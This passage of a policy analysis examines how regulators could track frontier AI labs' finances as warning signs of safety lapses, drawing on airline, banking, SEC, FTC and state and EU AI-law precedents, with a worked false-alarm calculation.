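| Main weakness | No reader has a duty to protect the public | The regulator may fail to act | The lab chooses and pays the auditor |

### Publishing accounts above a size threshold

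Strauss and colleagues would change three rules to bring large private labs into the SEC's reporting system. The SEC would count every investor behind a special-purpose vehicle and exempt fewer employees from the count. A company would also have to start reporting once it had raised a certain amount under Regulation D, the usual exemption for private fundraising. They suggest a lifetime limit of $1 billion, or 250 shareholders. Moini would instead add triggers such as valuation, revenue or capital raised.

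Moini is probably too optimistic in thinking this would need no new statute. Congress wrote the shareholder test and the employee exemption into the Securities Exchange Act, so it would most likely have to add a valuation trigger itself. But the Act lets the SEC define who counts as a holder, so the agency could probably look through SPVs on its own. The imaginary lab with 150 direct shareholders and 20 SPVs of 100 investors each would then go from 170 holders to 2,150, just above the limit of 2,000. It could get back under by buying out two of the SPVs.

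A $1 billion limit would cover many start-ups that have nothing to do with AI, but it would also cover labs without sales, which the revenue thresholds in state AI laws miss.

The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors, but it has no safety role, so it can't tell a lab whose published figures are getting worse to test a model for longer. Investors may respond to worse figures by charging more for loans, which adds to the financial strain. If a company might not survive the next year, accounting rules require it to warn of "substantial doubt" about its future, and that warning can drive away customers.

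The best evidence for publication is the mining rule, but that rule covered safety records, not finances. Strauss and colleagues also point to a 2023 SEC rule that requires listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding it is material, and they propose a similar requirement for AI incidents. They think the cyber rule seems to have worked, because companies now disclose attacks sooner and in a more comparable form, but this doesn't show whether hackers succeed less often. Their data on AI filings are not encouraging, since a language model classed two-thirds of the filings as good news.

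### Airlines in financial trouble

American aviation regulators have linked airlines' finances to safety checks for decades. Before a new airline can fly, the Department of Transportation must find it "fit, willing, and able". As part of that test, the airline normally needs enough money to cover its start-up costs and three months of ordinary operating costs without any revenue.

OpenAI would easily meet such a test today. It is on course to spend about $80 billion in 2026, so it would need $20 billion to pass, and even the lower estimate of its cash is four times that. The test would matter more for a smaller lab, or for OpenAI when its largest computing bills fall due.

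Established airlines must tell the department about major changes in their ownership, management or operations, and the department can suspend or revoke an airline's certificate if the airline is no longer fit. Larger airlines, including private ones, also file quarterly accounts with the department, which publishes most of the figures. The FAA, the department's safety agency, tells its inspectors to watch an airline more closely if it is in financial trouble or growing fast. Poor accounts therefore lead to extra inspections, but the FAA needs evidence of a safety problem before it grounds an aircraft.

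This is the closest precedent for a lab regulator, but its record is mixed. In 1988 the department investigated Texas Air, the heavily indebted owner of Eastern Air Lines, and found it fit to continue. Two years later, prosecutors charged Eastern and several of its managers with falsifying maintenance records from 1985 to 1989, and the airline pleaded guilty to some of the charges. Eastern's finances were a valid warning sign, but the inspectors who followed it up missed the problem.

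ValuJet, by contrast, was very profitable and growing fast. In February 1996, FAA staff recommended in a memo that the agency consider recertifying the airline, in effect making it prove again that it was safe. The agency had not done so by May, when a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board.

In 2005 the Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the FAA's oversight of airlines that were cutting costs to survive. Inspectors had failed to complete about a quarter of their planned inspections, and many of the missed inspections were in areas they had already marked as risky.

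United, US Airways, Delta, Northwest and American all went through bankruptcy between 2002 and 2013. None of them lost a passenger in a crash of its own mainline jets while bankrupt, although regional partners of US Airways and Delta had fatal crashes. Extra inspections may have helped, but crashes had become so rare by then that luck could also explain the result, and Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines in earlier decades either. Nobody seems to have compared distressed airlines that got extra inspections with similar ones that didn't.

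### Hedge funds and banks

Form PF is a confidential report that managers of private investment funds file with the SEC. Congress ordered it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators discovered how little they knew about hedge funds. Managers report how much a fund has borrowed and from whom, how quickly it could sell its investments, and how quickly its investors could withdraw their money. The largest hedge fund managers file every quarter.

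In 2023 the SEC decided that quarterly reports were too slow for emergencies and required large hedge fund managers to report certain events within 72 hours, such as losing a fifth of a fund's value within ten business days. A lab's equivalent might be a missed payment to a supplier, a breached loan covenant or an investor's decision to withhold promised funding. A similar rule would suit AI better than quarterly reports alone, because a lab can train, test and release a model between one quarterly report and the next.

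The SEC can question or examine a fund manager whose figures look bad, but Form PF gives it no power to make the fund borrow less. Regulators have used the data mostly to study the whole market, often after the event. Economists at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, for example, used it to work out what hedge funds had done when the market for US government bonds seized up in March 2020. The form has given regulators information they lacked, but it is not known whether it has prevented a failure.

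There is better evidence that supervision changes behaviour at banks, where supervisors can do more than read reports. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, economists who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested this in a 2020 paper. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their own district, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of very large ones. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, had steadier results and grew just as fast. This suggests that a few extra examiners could make a lab more careful without slowing it down much, though a bank's risks are far easier to measure.

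Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had foreseen much of the trouble. The Federal Reserve's own review found 31 open warnings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. The supervisors had the figures and legal powers they needed, but they acted too slowly.

### What the FTC learned from the labs' contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has already forced private labs to hand over sensitive contracts. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order a company to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about the partnerships between the two labs and the three cloud companies. It asked for the agreements and also asked how the partnerships affected decisions about new product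 releases, a question very close to what a safety regulator would ask.

The FTC's staff published their findings in January 2025. They described four kinds of terms.

| Contract term | What it could tell a safety regulator |
|---|---|
| The cloud companies received large stakes in the labs and a share of some revenue | Who gains from an early release |
| They gained some rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to limit the lab's other partnerships | Who could object to a delay |
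| The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services | How much of the money raised was free to spend on anything else |
| The cloud companies had access to sensitive technical and business information | Which outsiders could see trouble coming |

The third term affects any calculation of runway. If a lab receives $10 billion and must spend $7 billion of it with the investor, it has only $3 billion left for salaries, safety tests and other suppliers.

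The FTC's study took a year, and the public version left out details that the companies considered confidential. The FTC collected the figures only once, so it had no later ones to compare and no plan for responding if they got worse. The study showed that a regulator can get the contracts, but it did not show that having them improves safety.

The FTC could ask again without a new law. Section 6(b) lets it require annual reports as well as special ones, and in the 1970s it used that power to make several hundred large manufacturers report their results for each line of business every year. The companies sued, and the courts sided with the FTC. An agency normally needs White House approval to put the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are fewer than ten American frontier labs. The FTC's staff are experts on competition and would need help to judge whether a lab had cut its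 safety tests short.

### What AI laws already require

California, New York and the European Union have each chosen an office to receive confidential safety reports from frontier labs. None requires labs to submit their financial accounts, but a regulator could build on what each already has.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
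| Regular reports | Summaries of the risks from models the lab uses internally, normally every three months | The same | A report on each new model, with six-monthly updates for the most capable |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Link to money | Full duties start at $500 million of yearly revenue | The same threshold, a list of major owners, and a power to require further reports | Managers must oversee the resources that go to managing risk |

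California's law protects the labs' quarterly summaries well. They are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with "a specific need to know" may see them, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text. But a lab can choose a different schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no right to refuse. The office mainly prepares for wildfires and earthquakes, so it is also unlikely to have staff who can interpret a compute contract. The state's attorney general enforces the penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

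New York made a more promising choice. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that this office can write its own rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and its examiners routinely judge whether a company can pay what it owes.

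The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large private lab to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. The lab files this statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A listed lab names only owners of 50% or more, but its SEC filings disclose the smaller owners. The labs share the cost of running the office. They need its agreement to report less often than every three months.

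The office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. It could argue that these may cover a lab's cash and payment schedule, because a lab that runs out of money can't keep its safety promises. A lab could answer that the law's examples all concern safety documents, such as reports after an incident. The wording seems broad enough to include a short financial form, but a court might disagree, and Congress could override both state laws.

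Penalties in both states are small. New York can fine a lab up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for breaking its own published safety framework. A 90-day delay could cost Anthropic about $8 billion in sales, so the larger fine is less than 0.04% of the sales it might keep by breaking the rules. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing the ownership statement. A lab can also avoid a violation by changing its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause.

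The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering money. Developers who sign it agree that their top management will oversee whether the people responsible for managing serious risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also lists signs of a healthy safety culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. It sets no minimum budget, but a lab's report on each model must describe the access and other resources the lab gave its own testers and outside evaluators.

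artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) stresses that the Code is optional, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information from any provider covered by the Act. The AI Office could ask a signatory what share of its safety teams' computing requests it had granted, and a lab that had signed the Code could hardly call that question irrelevant.

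In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed using the Defense Production Act to require quarterly reports from developers of the largest models. The reports would have covered training plans, security and test results, but not finances. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

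The Trump administration has since turned to auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

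Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
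| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors will arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they also have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Its reports go to the company's own board, and it doesn't require anyone to publish them or send them to a regulator.

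These auditors won't examine the accounts, so they could confirm that a lab's rules require two weeks of tests without learning that a $30 billion payment depended on skipping the second week. It would help if they expanded their work slightly, by asking whether any contract ties money to a release and comparing funding deadlines with the dates on which executives overruled or shortened a test.

Since the mid-2000s, auditors of larger American listed companies have had to say whether the company has effective internal controls, meaning checks on its own accounts. Rice and Weber (2012) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weakness at the time. Silicon Valley Bank's auditor approved its accounts two weeks before the bank failed. If auditors often miss weak financial controls after a century of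 studying them, they will probably miss more weak controls over AI models.

The auditor's independence may matter even more. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

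This is the strongest evidence for any of the three designs, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. Smoke is easier to measure than a model's tendencies, so the improvement might be smaller at AI labs. But under the Accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. New York already charges labs to fund its new office. If the law allowed it, the office could use a similar fee to hire auditors and assign them to labs.

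### How many alarms would be false?

Whoever receives the figures will want to know how far to trust a worrying one as a sign of a safety lapse. In an invented example, a regulator follows six labs for a year, and three of the 24 lab-quarters contain a serious lapse. The regulator's financial warning signal flags 80% of the lab-quarters with a lapse and 30% of those without one. The table gives average results, so it contains fractions.

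| | Serious lapse | No serious lapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| No alarm | 0.6 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Total | 3 | 21 | 24 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 6.3) = 28%

If a signal catches four lapses in five but also goes off in 30% of the quarters without one, nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false, because quarters without a lapse are so much more common. Halving the false-alarm rate to 15% would raise the share of real alarms only to 43%. The signal is still useful to an inspector, because an alarm more than doubles the chance of finding a lapse, from 12.5% for a quarter picked at random. In a quarter with no alarm, the chance is about 4%.

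The assumptions are probably generous. Suppose the signal flags only general financial strain, labs are under strain in half of all quarters, and strain makes lapses 10% more common, roughly the size of the effects in other industries. A flagged quarter would then have a 13.1% chance of a lapse, barely above the 12.5% average for all quarters. A regulator would need a more specific signal, such as a payment that depends on a release date.

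Real financial warnings have a similar problem. Carson and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on auditors' warnings that a company might not survive the year. About 80% to 90% of the companies that received one survived, while nearly half of those that went bankrupt had received no warning.

An alarm can therefore justify questions or an inspection, but not a penalty. If the regulator in the example fined a lab for every quarter that raised an alarm, about six of the fines would be undeserved and two or three deserved. Labs would also learn to hide their financial trouble.

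An inspection makes the evidence much stronger. If inspectors find 80% of the real lapses they look into and wrongly report a lapse in 10% of the other cases, about 1.9 real lapses and 0.6 false ones remain after both steps. Three-quarters of the findings are then real, which is a fair basis for a formal investigation. But the regulator also misses more lapses, because either the alarm or the inspectors fail to catch about 1.1 of the three.

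### What should follow an alarm?

The first response should be cheap for both sides, and it should fit the kind of pressure that the figures suggest.

| What the regulator sees | First response | Finding that would justify stronger action |
|---|---|---|
| A payment depends on releasing a model by a certain date | Ask for the test schedule and watch the final tests | The lab skipped or shortened a test it had promised |
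| Cash would last less than 12 months | Ask for monthly figures and a list of planned cuts | Safety teams lost staff or computing they needed for promised work |
| Sales growth suddenly slows | Interview safety staff without their managers | Managers pressed staff to change a test result |
| A price war begins | Compare the lab's current safety policy with the previous one | The lab released a model with weaker protections than its policy required |

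The 12-month line is arbitrary, but that matters less if crossing it leads only to a phone call and a request for documents.

Even a false alarm can be expensive if it delays a launch. At about $8 billion per 90 days, a one-week delay would cost Anthropic roughly $600 million. Inspectors should therefore work alongside the lab's own testers rather than wait for them to finish. They should also watch some labs whose figures have raised no alarm, since Anthropic had plenty of cash when it dropped its promise to pause.

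Regulators would need stronger powers for the rare cases in which an inspection finds a lapse. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. The two state laws rely on fines that a lab could easily afford, and neither clearly allows the office that reads the reports to postpone a release. A New York official with better figures might therefore know why a lab was hurrying and still be unable to slow it down.

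### Regulators who grow too close to the labs

A regulator that supervises only half a dozen companies can easily come to share their views. Its staff will talk to the same few executives every quarter and may hope to work for them later at several times the salary. New York's office will also depend on the labs' fees, though that is common in bank supervision and the labs can't choose to stop paying.

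State regulators may be especially lenient. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state supervisors did. One explanation is that state officials worry more about local jobs. California has a similar reason to be lenient with AI companies, because it collects a great deal of tax from them and their employees.

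The federal government has other conflicts of interest. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead the task force behind the Accord's deadlines. Intelligence agencies are potential customers of the labs they would be judging, and an official who knew that a lab had four months of cash left could use that to win an argument about a contract. A reporting law should therefore limit both who may see the figures and what officials may do with them. Both state laws let the receiving office share reports with other parts of government largely at its own discretion.

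If the regulator published how it responded to financial alarms, that would help outsiders notice if it had stopped asking hard questions. From 2028 the New York office must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, and it could add how many financial alarms it saw and how many it followed up. It would have to be careful with details, because there are so few labs that readers could probably guess which one had been close to running out of money.

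### Leaks

A regulator can lose confidential figures, as the SEC did in 2016 when hackers broke into its filing system and stole companies' results before publication. The SEC later brought charges alleging that traders used the results to make at least $4.1 million. A lab's payment schedule would be worth far more than that to a supplier negotiating with the lab.

A regulator can reduce the damage by collecting less. It needs to know how many months of cash a lab has and what the lab owes each year, but it rarely needs the price per chip. For the most sensitive contracts, examiners could read the full text at the lab's offices and take away only notes on the clauses that affect a release. But they then couldn't easily compare contracts between labs, or go back to check a clause that later proved important.

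### Labs outside the regulator's reach

Archegos, a private investment firm that managed one family's money, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. Firms of that kind didn't have to file Form PF, the confidential report that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, so the reporting system had no data on Archegos. An AI reporting law could similarly miss a lab if it exempted that type of company from filing.

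New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A lab that wants American customers can hardly avoid New York, but one that trained a powerful model elsewhere and used it only for its own research might fall outside the law. California's law would still cover that lab if it met the revenue threshold and the state had jurisdiction. A federal law would close most of these gaps within the United States.

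Regulators would find it harder to get figures from foreign labs. Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because they are listed in Hong Kong, but DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is private, and an American regulator has no practical way to make it report. The EU can require reports from any company that offers a model on its market, but it would struggle to enforce this against a company with no European office, especially once people can download the model freely.

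This limits what a regulator can do about competitive pressure. If an American lab loosens a safety requirement because a foreign rival has gone ahead without one, the regulator can see the American lab's books and test the rival's released models, but it can't find out whether the rival has the money to keep competing.
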